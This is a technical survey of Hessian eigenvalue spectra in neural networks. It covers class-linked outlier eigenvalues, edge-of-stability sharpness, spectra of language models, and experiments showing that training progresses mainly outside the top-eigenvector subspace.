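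A mean shared by a layer's inputs can produce outliers in that layer's block of the Hessian, and batch normalisation could suppress them by removing this mean. Before normalisation, a unit computes w·x from its weights w and inputs x. Subtracting the batch average, w·x̄, leaves w·(x − x̄), whose derivative with respect to w is x − x̄ instead of x. If the software treats the average as a constant, the derivative is still x, which includes the shared mean, so this detail of the calculation can make a large difference. Differences between the class means remain after the subtraction in either case, which may be why Papyan's VGG11 had clear outliers despite its batch normalisation.

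### Step size and batch size

The optimiser also limits how large an outlier can become. In full-batch runs by Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, the sharpness typically rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and stayed near that value. On a quadratic loss, training would diverge above that level.

Networks can recover from this instability because their curvature changes as the weights move. The two-weight network with output w₁w₂ and target 1 shows how. Its loss is ½e², where e = w₁w₂ − 1 is the error. One step of gradient descent replaces w₁ with w₁ − ηew₂ and w₂ with w₂ − ηew₁. Squaring and subtracting gives an exact rule for the imbalance between the weights:

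new (w₁² − w₂²) = (1 − η²e²)(w₁² − w₂²).

At a minimum, w₁w₂ = 1 and the sharpness is w₁² + w₂², so minima with more unequal weights are sharper. As long as η|e| is below 1, every step with a nonzero error reduces the imbalance and moves the network towards a flatter minimum. The effect grows with the square of the error, so it is strongest when the oscillations are large.

With η = 0.5, the limit 2/η is 4. If training starts at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.55, the initial error is 0.1, and the minimum with the same imbalance has a sharpness of about 4.2. Since this is above the limit, the error flips sign at each step and grows, reaching about 0.2 in size after 11 steps. By then the imbalance has shrunk enough that the corresponding minimum has a sharpness just below 4. The oscillations then start to shrink, and the network can settle.

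This explains the upper limit but not why the sharpness tends to climb towards it. Litman's 2026 theorem on the average curvature along the steps doesn't explain the climb either, because it assumes that training keeps moving without diverging. In classifiers, the early growth of G may partly explain the climb. With cross-entropy, the fall in ε(1 − ε) can eventually bring the sharpness back below the limit.

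Where the limit holds, the size of the largest outlier depends on the step size as much as on the data. A network trained with η = 0.01 would have a sharpness near 200, and the same network trained with η = 0.02 would have one near 100. Neither value would be a good measure of how hard the classes are to separate. The limit also applies to every other outlier, so if several would otherwise exceed it, training can reduce them to similar values.

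Batch size changes the outliers even when the learning rate stays the same. Sagun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST digits with batches of 10 and of 512, using the same learning rate and number of steps. The larger batches produced larger outliers but did not change their number.

The larger-batch run processed about 51 times as many images in total, so its larger eigenvalues are unlikely to come from too little training. Its batch size of 512 is more than half of the training set, so the run was close to full-batch training. Its sharpness may therefore have risen towards 2/η, while the noise in batches of 10 may have kept the other network in a flatter region. Comparing both networks' sharpness with 2/η during training would test this explanation.

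## What happens when there are no classes, or tens of thousands of them?

Almost all the evidence for one outlier per class comes from problems with about ten classes of similar size. Regression has no classes, so studying it can show whether outliers appear without them. At the other extreme, language models are classifiers with tens of thousands of classes, some of them thousands of times more common than others.

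### A deep linear network

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, calculated the Hessian spectrum of a network without classes or activation functions. The network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn (L is the number of layers, not the loss). Gradient descent with squared loss trains it to reproduce a fixed linear map. The inputs are whitened, so their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The target map passes on r directions of the input at full strength and sets the others to zero.

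A chain of single weights shows how depth affects the largest eigenvalue. Suppose the output is w₁w₂…w_L times the input, the target is the input itself, and every weight is 1. A small change to any one weight changes the output by the same amount, so every entry of the Hessian is 1. This L × L matrix has one eigenvalue of L and L − 1 zeros. For L = 2, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, as in the earlier two-weight network at (1, 1). The large eigenvalue corresponds to changing all the weights by the same amount, so that their effects on the output add up.

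In a wider network, the same reasoning applies to every connection between an input direction and an output direction. Some connections can change through any layer, and others only through the first or the last:

| Connection | Layers that can change it | Eigenvalue | Number | Number for r = 10, 20 inputs, 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used input to used output | all L | L | r² | 100 |
| used input to unused output | last | 1 | r(d_out − r) | 100 |
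| unused input to used output | first | 1 | r(d_in − r) | 100 |
| unused input to unused output | none alone | 0 | (d_in − r)(d_out − r) | 100 |

With five layers, the example therefore has 100 eigenvalues of 5 and 200 of 1, and the rest are zero. These are the values at the end of training for a network whose layers start out aligned with the target, equally strong in every used direction and with zero strength in the unused ones.

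Deng and colleagues checked the result on a three-layer network with 10 inputs, 16 outputs, hidden layers of 20 units and r = 4. Its Hessian had 16 large eigenvalues, about 3 times the size of the next 72. In further runs with two to seven layers, this ratio tracked the number of layers, even with a tanh activation after every layer.

The paper's calculation refutes the view that outliers must come from unequal eigenvalues in the data covariance, because whitened inputs have equal variance in every direction. However, the two groups exist only because the target does not depend on some directions, which is a property of the data. If r equals both the number of inputs and the number of outputs, the second group has r(d_in + d_out − 2r) = 0 members at any depth. Depth sets the ratio between the groups but does not create them, so the paper's title claims too much.

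The result also matches the outliers of classifiers poorly. It gives r² large eigenvalues, or 100 for r = 10, and they are only L times as large as the next group. In the ResNet-50 that Vigna and Bontemps measured, each of the eight leading eigenvalues was more than a thousand times the median of the bulk. This comparison is rough because that median includes directions that would be exactly flat in the linear network. The count of r² does agree with the C² equal eigenvalues that Garrod and Keating derived for squared loss. Deng and colleagues leave the zeros out of what they call the bulk. Someone who included them could reasonably count 300 outliers in the example instead of 100.

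### Equal eigenvalues from a hidden symmetry

Arjevani starts from the fact that symmetry forces eigenvalues to be equal. Suppose a rotation or reordering g of the parameters leaves the Hessian unchanged. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then so is gv. If gv is not a multiple of v, the eigenvalue occurs at least twice.

A 10 × 10 matrix with 5 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else has nine eigenvalues of 5.5 and one of 0.5. Reordering its rows and columns in the same way doesn't change it. Suppose we add a symmetric matrix that does change under such reordering and whose eigenvalues all lie between −1 and 1. The nine equal eigenvalues spread out but stay between 4.5 and 6.5, while the tenth stays below 1.5, so there are still nine outliers when the reordering symmetry is slightly broken.

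Arjevani argues that measured spectra contain clusters of eigenvalues because the trained network is close to a reference configuration whose Hessian has more symmetry. Finding this configuration may require changing the architecture slightly, adjusting the data distribution, or measuring distances between parameters differently. For data from k Gaussian clusters, the reference Hessian has only 2k − 1 eigenvalues that stay away from zero, including a group of k − 1 equal ones. Returning to the original problem splits that group into k − 1 separate outliers. In Arjevani's example, 15 Gaussian clusters at random positions give 14 outliers.

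Two clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have extra symmetry and give a different number of outliers. If the network has no bias in its last layer, the nonzero eigenvalues form three pairs of equal values. Restoring the bias splits two of the pairs, and the leading pair becomes two isolated outliers. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun also found two outliers in 2016, which matches C rather than C − 1.

The symmetry that explains the equal eigenvalues is hard to find. The familiar symmetries of a ReLU network are reordering its hidden units and scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down. At a typical trained point, all of these change the weights, so they can't be the explanation. Arjevani instead combines symmetries of the network's derivatives with symmetries of the data. In the two-cluster problem, swapping the two input coordinates leaves the data distribution unchanged, and at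 the minimum Arjevani analyses, each first-layer unit gives the two coordinates equal weight. The loss therefore has the same curvature along a unit's weight on the first coordinate as along its weight on the second.

The same method explains much of the bulk before training. Averaged over random starting weights, the Hessian of a network with two hidden layers of h units has one small eigenvalue that occurs at least (h − 1)² times. For h = 100, two inputs and two outputs, that is at least 9,801 of the 10,602 eigenvalues. The size of this eigenvalue shrinks at least as fast as 1/h. Arjevani proves that when h is large, the Hessian for a single random draw of the weights also has nearly all its eigenvalues near zero.

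The detailed analysis covers fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers. Arjevani only sketches how it extends to AlexNet, ResNet-18, graph networks and transformers, and leaves the full treatment to later papers. On MNIST, the spectrum has the same organisation once the analysis accounts for the way distances between parameters are measured. Images have no exact symmetry between classes, so it is less clear for them how near the reference has to be.

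Arjevani criticises the class-mean explanation for decomposing the spectrum after training without saying why training produces those parts. But that explanation complements Arjevani's symmetry argument. Papyan uses cluster centres to predict the outliers from a C × C matrix of dot products. If the classes are interchangeable, C − 1 of this matrix's eigenvalues are equal, as in the 10 × 10 example. Symmetry explains why these eigenvalues form a group, but their size depends on the gradients, which Papyan measured.

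### Regression and self-supervised training

Arjevani's strongest objection to explanations based on classes comes from a regression problem. The inputs are Gaussian with d coordinates, and the target is the sum of the positive coordinates. The number of outliers grows in proportion to d, even though the trained network has only one output and any rule that ties outliers to the number of outputs would predict about one.

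Linear regression shows why a single output can produce many large eigenvalues. For the model w·x with squared loss, the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs, so it has as many large eigenvalues as there are directions in which the inputs are large. In a deep network, the gradient of the output takes the place of x, and it can vary along many directions even if the output is one number.

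Outliers therefore appear only when groups of inputs or connections share strong directions. These directions come from the classes in a classification problem and from the input coordinates in Arjevani's regression problem.

Self-supervised training uses images without their labels. A common method makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to give both copies similar outputs. Manna, Pal and Bhattacharya (2021), in *MIO*, estimated Hessian spectra for several such methods, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Every spectrum had a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and some negative ones. The spectrum for one method, BYOL, also had several eigenvalues above 200.

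They did not compare the number of outliers with the number of image categories, and their data would not have allowed a reliable comparison. They estimated each spectrum with 100 Lanczos steps, which return only 100 values for a network with about 11 million parameters. Each value can stand for anything from one eigenvalue to millions, so the number of values in a range does not show how many eigenvalues are there. They nevertheless used the number of positive values below 1, which ranged from 10 to 15 in three versions of their method, as a measure of how many directions are flat.

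It isn't obvious how many outliers to expect without class labels. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR use a cross-entropy loss in which the network must pick out an image's other copy from the rest of the batch. With 128 images in a batch, the network chooses among 255 candidates, which change at every step. The outliers could correspond to the ten categories if the network groups similar images together, but we can't tell from Manna and colleagues' measurements whether they do.

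### Classes of very different sizes

The softmax regression with orthogonal classes shows what to expect when some classes are rarer than others. Each class contributes the eigenvalues of its own softmax matrix, multiplied by its share π of the examples. If the model gives the wrong answers a total probability of ε, a class contributes one larger eigenvalue,

π ε(1 − ε)C/(C − 1),

and C − 2 smaller ones of π ε/(C − 1).

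Suppose that ε is 0.1, nine of ten classes are equally common, and the tenth is a hundred times rarer. Each common class has a larger eigenvalue of about 0.011 and smaller ones of about 0.0012. The rare class's larger eigenvalue is only 0.00011, which is below the common classes' smaller ones, so the ten classes produce only nine outliers. Networks often fit rare classes less well, which raises ε. But ε(1 − ε) can't exceed 0.25, less than three times its value here, so a poor fit can't offset a hundredfold difference in frequency.

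None of the classifier measurements described so far deliberately varied the class sizes, so this is a prediction from a simple model.

In language models, the differences are much larger. The classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token from those before it. As a rough rule, the k-th most common word in a text is 1/k times as frequent as the most common one. Applying this rule to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, with ε = 0.5 for all of them, gives:

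| Rank of the token | Share of the text | Larger eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.88% | 0.0022 |
| 1,000 | 0.0088% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50,000 | 0.00018% | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The eigenvalues fall smoothly, with no gap after the last large one. The smaller eigenvalues of the most common token, at about 8.8 × 10⁻⁷, exceed the larger eigenvalue of the rarest. Even in this idealised model, which has one large direction for each class, nobody could count the classes from the spectrum.

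Small eigenvalues also make learning slow, as in the two-parameter bowl. In 2024, Kunstner and co-authors traced part of the Adam optimiser's advantage in language modelling to this kind of imbalance. Plain gradient descent learned rare tokens much more slowly than common ones, while Adam made progress on both.

### Power laws in language models

The eigenvalues measured in language models seem to fall smoothly. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* that the eigenvalues of well-trained convolutional networks and language models follow a power law, with the k-th largest proportional to k^(−s) for some exponent s. In the language model that Meterez and colleagues measured, s was close to 1, the value in the table above.

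That agreement is suggestive, but token frequencies can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also found power laws in convolutional networks, which usually train on classes of equal size. *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* tries to explain s through the gradients. It writes s as the product of two exponents, one for how quickly gradient strength falls from one direction to the next, and one for how steeply curvature rises with gradient strength. The second exponent was close to 2 in the inner convolutional layers of ResNet-18 and VGG-11, as expected if curvature comes from squared gradients, but it departed from 2 in GPT-2.

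Tang and colleagues also found that the power law predicted generalisation in language models, while sharpness, which often predicts it in convolutional networks, was almost useless. Sharpness is still the most common measure of curvature in studies of training, as Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. It is a single eigenvalue, so tracking it doesn't show how many outliers there are.

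### What a large number of classes does to the matrix

In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025), Dong, Zhang and colleagues studied how the number of classes affects where the Hessian's large and small entries lie. They divided each layer's part of the matrix into blocks, one for every pair of units in that layer, and compared the diagonal blocks with the rest.

In softmax regression with small random weights, each class has a probability of about 1/C. The softmax matrix then has entries of about (1/C)(1 − 1/C) on the diagonal and −1/C² elsewhere. Hessian blocks that link two different classes are therefore weaker than diagonal blocks by a factor of about C − 1, which is 9 for ten classes and about 32,000 for the vocabulary of Llama 2. Dong and colleagues proved a precise version of this for Gaussian inputs. They also proved that, in networks with one hidden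 layer, the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal blocks falls like 1/C in the output layer and 1/√C in the hidden layer. In their experiments, the block pattern within layers persisted throughout training.

They stress that this result is about the matrix's structure, not its spectrum. Rotating the two-parameter bowl, for example, changes every entry of its Hessian but neither of its eigenvalues. The output layer's spectrum is still simple to calculate early in training, when a language model may have learned little more than how common each token is and so predicts nearly the same probabilities in every context. Each eigenvalue of the output layer's block is then an eigenvalue of the softmax matrix times an eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix. The k-th eigenvalue of the softmax matrix lies between the frequencies of the k-th and (k + 1)-th most common tokens. If the features share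 a large mean, the block therefore has a series of C − 1 eigenvalues that fall off with token frequency.

Hidden layers can't have the same structure. In *Dissecting Hessian*, a layer has about C − 1 outliers because the Hessian with respect to the layer's outputs has rank about C − 1. That rank can't exceed the number of outputs. For example, a model in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of weight matrices, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 but a width of only 768. In a layer with 768 outputs, this mechanism could produce at most 768 outliers for each dominant direction of the layer's inputs.

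In research on language models, "outlier" can also mean an outlier dimension, a coordinate of the model's internal state with unusually large values. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that these dimensions help the model predict frequent tokens. Outlier dimensions are not eigenvalues, but one that is large in every context would give the features a large shared mean, which is one way to produce outlier eigenvalues in the Hessian. These experiments did not test that connection.

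### Spectra of language models

*HessFormer* tests whether a language model's outliers depend on its data. On random data, the Hessian of a trained model had a large peak near zero and no outliers. On news articles, the spectrum of a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a long tail with outliers. The number of outliers increased with the amount of text, whereas in image classifiers it hardly changes with sample size. More text contains more of the rare tokens, which might explain the increase. But *HessFormer* usually runs Lanczos without reorthogonalisation, so some of the extra outliers may be ghost eigenvalues.

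The same work gives the ten values from a Lanczos run on the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with Wikipedia text. Six lie between about −82,000 and −7,000, one is close to zero, and three lie between about 4,000 and 21,000. Each value has a weight, which estimates the share of all eigenvalues near it. The weights of the nine values away from zero add up to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly 50 eigenvalues. A run on news text gives about 26. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, far more than either estimate, but ten steps are too few to rule out one outlier per token, since the weight near zero could include thousands of moderately large eigenvalues.

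The large negative eigenvalues depend partly on the text used to compute the Hessian. Pythia-12B was trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Its Hessian had large negative eigenvalues on a small sample of the Pile, but they disappeared on a larger sample. On Wikipedia text they shrank but remained. Since nobody outside the company knows exactly what the DeepSeek model was trained on, its negative eigenvalues may come from unfamiliar text, a small sample or both.

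None of these studies compares the number of outliers with vocabulary size. *HessFormer* notes that its method doesn't produce individual eigenvalues to count. Ilin (2025), in *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)*, computes a small part of the Hessian and estimates the whole diagonal from repeated Hessian-vector products. As with the rotated bowl, the diagonal can't reveal the outliers.

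Counting layer by layer would take less computation, but it doesn't work if the layers interact strongly. In 2024, Zhang and co-authors measured spectra block by block and found that the blocks of transformers differ from one another much more than those of convolutional networks. Granziol and Juarev tested whether the interactions between layers are negligible in Qwen-0.6B, which has 28 layers. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector and recorded the result for one layer, then repeated this with the vector set to zero in all the other layers. If the layers didn't interact, the two results would be identical. The relative error averaged 0.94, and the cosine between the results averaged 0.31.

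This is consistent with the theory of Dong and colleagues, which is about units within a layer. The contributions of the 27 other layers add up, so a layer can still interact more strongly with itself than with any one of them. If the layers are of similar size and their contributions are independent, the two averages imply that a layer's own block is about 1.7 times as strong as a typical block between layers. The interactions between layers are still far from negligible, so layerwise counts can't replace a count for the whole network.

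### The cost of counting to 50,000

Lanczos requires at least one Hessian-vector product and one stored vector per eigenvalue. For the 70-billion-parameter model, *HessFormer* reports 24 GPU-hours per product. At that rate, 128,000 products would take 3.1 million GPU-hours, or 44 years on the eight GPUs used. The vectors would take up about 36 petabytes in single precision.

The calculation is demanding but possible for small models. Pythia-160M has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and storing 50,000 vectors for it would take 32 terabytes. Granziol and Juarev found that storing the vectors in bfloat16, which would halve the space needed, barely changed the spectrum. They measured 2.2 seconds per product on eight GPUs for the larger Qwen-0.6B, using a batch of 160 sequences. At that speed, 50,000 products would take about 30 hours.

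But 160 sequences are too few to include every token. Even the 1,000 examples that Granziol and Juarev used for Pythia-160M contain at most two million tokens, and by the 1/k rule the rarest token would appear about four times. Their estimated spectrum barely changed with thirty times as much text, but it could not have resolved the small eigenvalues of rare tokens. And if the spectrum falls as a power law, even an exact list of the top 50,000 eigenvalues may have no gap to show where the large ones end.

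## Does learning take place in the outlier directions?

Experiments since 2024 show that a classifier can learn without moving along the outlier eigenvectors, even though nearly all of its gradient can lie along them after a few dozen training steps. These eigenvectors span only about ten directions in a network with millions of parameters. Training went on about as well as before when researchers removed the part of each update that lay in this subspace, and the loss stopped falling when they kept only that part.

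### The gradient moves into the top subspace

Gur-Ari and colleagues split the gradient g into a part g_top, in the span of the top C eigenvectors, and a remainder orthogonal to it. They tracked the fraction

f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖².

They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained with minibatches but computed the gradient and Hessian for these measurements on the whole training set. In all three networks, f_top started low and rose close to 1 early in training. In the MNIST network, the top 20 eigenvectors together accounted for 20 percent of the squared gradient before training. Fifty steps later, the top 10 accounted for 93 percent and the next 10 for 1 percent.

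For a wider survey they used the cosine of the angle between g and Hg, which takes less computation because it needs only one Hessian-vector product. Its average late in training ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across nine set-ups, with the lowest values for networks trained on random labels and the highest for a regression on a noisy sine curve. The cosine is a weaker test than f_top because it equals 1 whenever g is an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, even one in the bulk. They also plotted f_top for six of the nine set-ups, not including the regression, and it again rose towards 1.

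The top subspace also persisted. After about 100 steps, the space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors still overlapped substantially with the same space much later in training, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The space spanned by the next ten soon drifted away. (The kink at C − 1 dimensions came from the same measurements.)

A small gradient step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². If 93 percent of ‖g‖² lies in the top subspace, a step along g_top alone should achieve 93 percent of the reduction. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen in this subspace, and proposed a version of Newton's method restricted to it. They did not train a network with projected updates, and warned that doing so might change the spectrum or make the top subspace move. In their toy model with two point-like clusters, the prediction holds because every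 other direction is exactly flat.

### Keeping or removing the top component

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran the missing experiment. They trained three small networks with squared loss and batches of 50:

| Network | Training data | Classes | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer fully connected, tanh | 5,000 MNIST digits | 10 | 0.01 |
| Three-layer convolutional, ReLU | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 0.001 |
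| Two-layer transformer | 1,000 film-review sentences from SST2, labelled positive or negative | 2 | 0.001 |

Training began with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and switched to one of two modified methods once the ratio ‖g_top‖/‖g‖, averaged over recent steps, exceeded 0.95. At that threshold, about 90 percent of the squared gradient norm lies in the top subspace. Dom-SGD keeps only the part of each update in the top subspace, and Bulk-SGD removes that part.

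Under Dom-SGD the loss stopped falling in all three networks, and over long runs it rose slowly. Under Bulk-SGD it fell about as fast as under SGD, although the updates had lost most of their length. Training was far from complete at the switch, when the convolutional network classified about 53 percent of its training images correctly and the transformer 69 percent of its sentences. Dom-SGD also failed to reduce the loss with cross-entropy, and in a VGG11 and a ResNet8 trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. In a preliminary run on all of MNIST, Bulk-SGD also matched SGD in test accuracy.

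*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeats the test for distributed training, in which several machines train separately and periodically average their weights. The gradient again aligned with the top subspace, but training progress came from the bulk directions.

The top directions do contribute during the first few dozen steps of training. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, varied when they made the switch in a fully connected network trained on 5,000 MNIST digits. When they switched at step 30, Dom-SGD kept lowering the loss until about step 50 and then stalled, while Bulk-SGD made slower progress in this early phase.

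### Why a large gradient can bring no progress

The two-parameter bowl L = ½(100x² + 0.01y²) shows how the two groups' results can both hold. At x = 0.1 and y = 10, each direction contributes 0.5 to the loss. The gradient is (10, 0.1), so x carries 99.99 percent of the squared gradient. On any quadratic loss, a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ that adds ℓ to the loss also adds 2λℓ to the squared gradient. f_top can therefore be high even when much loss remains in the bulk.

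Without noise, one step of gradient descent with η = 0.01 sets x to zero and reduces the loss from 1 to 0.5. The remaining loss comes from y, which shrinks far more slowly.

Now suppose the x-component of the gradient has minibatch noise with a standard deviation of 10. Each step still cancels the old value of x, but the noise replaces it with a new random value of typical size 0.1. On average, x contributes 0.5 to the loss and nearly all of the squared gradient, but the updates along x don't reduce its average contribution to the loss. If we keep only those updates, y stays at 10 and the loss stays around 1. If we remove them, x freezes at its current value, but y still roughly halves in 7,000 steps, just as it does with them, and its contribution to the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.125.

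The estimate η‖g‖² does not account for this. At x = 0.1 it predicts that a step will lower the loss by 1, although x contributes only 0.5 to the loss. Curvature and noise each cancel half of the predicted reduction.

Overshooting has the same effect without any noise. With η = 0.02, x alternates between 0.1 and −0.1. The gradient along x stays large, and each update undoes the previous one, while y steadily shrinks.

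Song and colleagues found evidence for both causes. When they switched the fully connected network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at step 20,000, ‖g_top‖/‖g‖ quickly fell almost to zero. When they made the opposite switch, it jumped back to nearly 1. The two methods followed almost the same path through parameter space, so a small displacement from that path must have been enough to change the gradient's direction. Larger batches weakened the alignment, and adding artificial noise to full-batch gradient descent strengthened it.

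With full batches and a larger step size, η = 0.1, the gradient moved into the top subspace only when the sharpness reached the stability limit, 2/η = 20. Keeping only the gradient's component in that subspace again stalled training, but removing that component did not. The same happened with sharpness-aware minimisation, which uses the gradient from a nearby point of higher loss to find flatter minima.

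Oscillation alone doesn't show whether noise or curvature is causing it. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) distinguishes the two by whether the optimiser would diverge on a fixed quadratic approximation of the loss. On the bowl, the noisy run with η = 0.01 would not diverge, but any run with η above 0.02 would.

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, analysed the effect of the step size on quadratic losses. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, with displacement c and gradient noise of variance κ², one step lowers the expected loss only if

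η < 2λ²c² / (λ³c² + λκ²).

(Their summary has λ⁴ instead of λ³.) If the noise on the bowl has a standard deviation of 10 in both directions, the limit at x = 0.1, y = 10 is 0.01 for x and 0.02 for y. At step sizes between these limits, a step along x alone raises the expected loss and a step along y alone lowers it. They prove that such a range exists for almost any degree of alignment short of 1 if the top eigenvalues are far enough above the bulk. However, they assume that the top subspace keeps a fixed share of all directions as the dimension grows, while a classifier's ten outlier directions make up a share that shrinks toward zero as the number of parameters grows.

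### Momentum and Adam

Momentum and Adam put a smaller part of each update in the top subspace than plain SGD does. In the fully connected network, the ratio ‖g_top‖/‖g‖, computed for the update instead of the gradient, was between 0.5 and 0.8 for SGD with momentum and between 0.05 and 0.5 for Adam. Keeping only the top-subspace part of each update still stopped the loss from falling.

To compare optimisers, Song and colleagues measured an effective learning rate in each subspace, which is how far a step goes against the gradient there, divided by the gradient's length there. For the fully connected network, the averages over the first 1,000 full-batch steps were:

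| Optimiser | Top subspace | Bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0012 | 0.1005 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.3317 | 0.4021 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0356 | 0.7301 |

Momentum adds each new gradient to a decaying sum of the earlier ones. With the decay factor of 0.9 used here, a steady gradient builds up to ten times its size, while gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel. This fits the tenfold increase in the bulk. All three networks trained faster when the effective rate in the bulk was higher.

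### Training in a fixed subspace

Dom-SGD recomputes the top subspace as the weights move. Other experiments confine training to directions fixed in advance, and some succeed with very few. Song and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Li and co-authors trained a ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 in only 15 directions without losing test accuracy. Those directions came from a principal component analysis of weights sampled during training, which finds the directions in which the samples vary most. On the bowl, this analysis would mostly pick out y, the direction in which the weights travel farthest, whereas the top eigenvector is x.

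Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, chose directions by how much training stretches or shrinks a small change in the starting weights. They measured this in a network with 4,810 parameters, trained on small images of digits, by differentiating the final weights with respect to the initial weights and taking the singular values of the resulting matrix. About 3,000 singular values were extremely close to 1, so training left changes in the corresponding directions almost unaltered. About 500 were larger than 1, and about 750 were clearly smaller.

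They then restricted training to part of the parameter space. Training succeeded when limited to the 300 or so directions that shrank most, or to the 1,000 or so that stretched most. When limited to the directions whose singular values were closest to 1, it needed about 4,000 of the 4,810 directions.

Belrose and Scherlis use "the bulk" to mean the unaltered directions, not the Hessian's bulk, so their finding that training fails there doesn't contradict Song's. For gradient descent with very small steps on a quadratic loss, the singular value along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is e^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the step size. On the bowl at t = 100, this is nearly zero for x and 0.37 for y. A third, exactly flat direction would have a singular value of 1. The Hessian's bulk includes both y and the flat direction, but only movement along y lowers the loss. So even if learning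 takes place in the Hessian's bulk, some directions in it may not matter.

### How the top directions affect sharpness

In Song and colleagues' fully connected network, removing the top component of the updates (Bulk-SGD) made the sharpness rise faster than it did under SGD, while Dom-SGD lowered it. Zakarin and Singh trained a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using Bulk-SGD from the first step. At a step size of 0.001, the network reached test accuracies of up to 42.4 percent, compared with 42.0 percent for SGD. At larger step sizes, Bulk-SGD often became unstable. On MNIST, where they tracked the eigenvalues, the sharpness kept rising instead of levelling off.

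In a network with output w₁w₂ and target 1, movement in the top direction can lower the sharpness. The gradient always points along (w₂, w₁), which at a minimum is the top eigenvector. Each step with learning rate η multiplies the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²e², where e is the error. Random noise in the target keeps the error from settling at zero, so the imbalance keeps shrinking, and the sharpness at the minimum falls with it. With η = 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, the imbalance shrinks by at least 0.25 percent per step on average.

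Suppose training starts at the minimum (2, 0.5), where the sharpness is 4.25. The average imbalance halves within about 280 steps, and a minimum with half the imbalance has a sharpness of about 2.7. Both values are well below the stability limit of 20, so the decline in sharpness doesn't depend on overshooting. Bulk-SGD would remove almost all of this movement.

A similar effect occurs in larger networks if the weights fluctuate along the top eigenvector with variance s². To second order, averaging over these fluctuations adds ½s²λ₁ to the loss, where λ₁ is the sharpness. The average gradient then includes a term that pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (2026) derives a correction of this kind from minibatch noise in the top subspace. Adding this correction to full-batch gradient descent brought the sharpness closer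 to that of SGD. According to the paper, the top subspace is important for explaining how sharpness changes, but is not where most of the decrease in loss occurs.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a formula in which noise reduces sharpness by an amount proportional to the step size and to the variance of the minibatch gradient along the top eigenvector. That variance should be inversely proportional to batch size, because a minibatch gradient is an average over its examples. The measured variance fell somewhat faster, as the batch size to the power −1.21. This supports the idea that noise kept Sagun and colleagues' network flatter with batches of 10 than with batches of 512, although the paper doesn't test that network.

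### Optimisers that treat the two parts differently

These results count against optimisers that work only in the top subspace. On the bowl, the Newton step that Gur-Ari and colleagues proposed would take x to zero and leave y at 10. The top eigenvectors are more useful for damping oscillations, which lets the optimiser take larger steps in the other directions.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, multiplied the top and bulk parts of each update by different factors. In a small transformer trained on SST2, changing the factor for the top part hardly affected the speed of training, but larger values caused more spikes in the loss. Tripling the bulk part alone sped up training, while tripling both parts made it diverge. They also halved the top part and quadrupled the bulk part in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100. After 50 epochs, both networks matched the test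 accuracy that a tuned baseline reached after 200.

Computing Hessian eigenvectors during training is slow, so for larger models Zhou and colleagues estimated the top directions from recent updates, which vary most along the directions in which they oscillate. With this method, language models with 72 and 134 million parameters and a small vision transformer matched AdamW in about half as many steps. For the smaller language model, training time fell from about 10.7 to 5.9 hours, but memory use rose from 10.2 to 18.2 gigabytes per GPU. Storing the extra vectors in 4 bits reduced memory use to 11.5 gigabytes, with a slightly higher loss. Because they estimated these directions separately for each block of parameters, the speed-up in these models is only indirect evidence about the outliers of the full Hessian.

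Faster training doesn't guarantee better generalisation. When Zakarin and Singh varied the two factors on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, larger steps in the bulk gave lower training loss, but the highest test accuracies came from settings that put relatively more weight on the top subspace.

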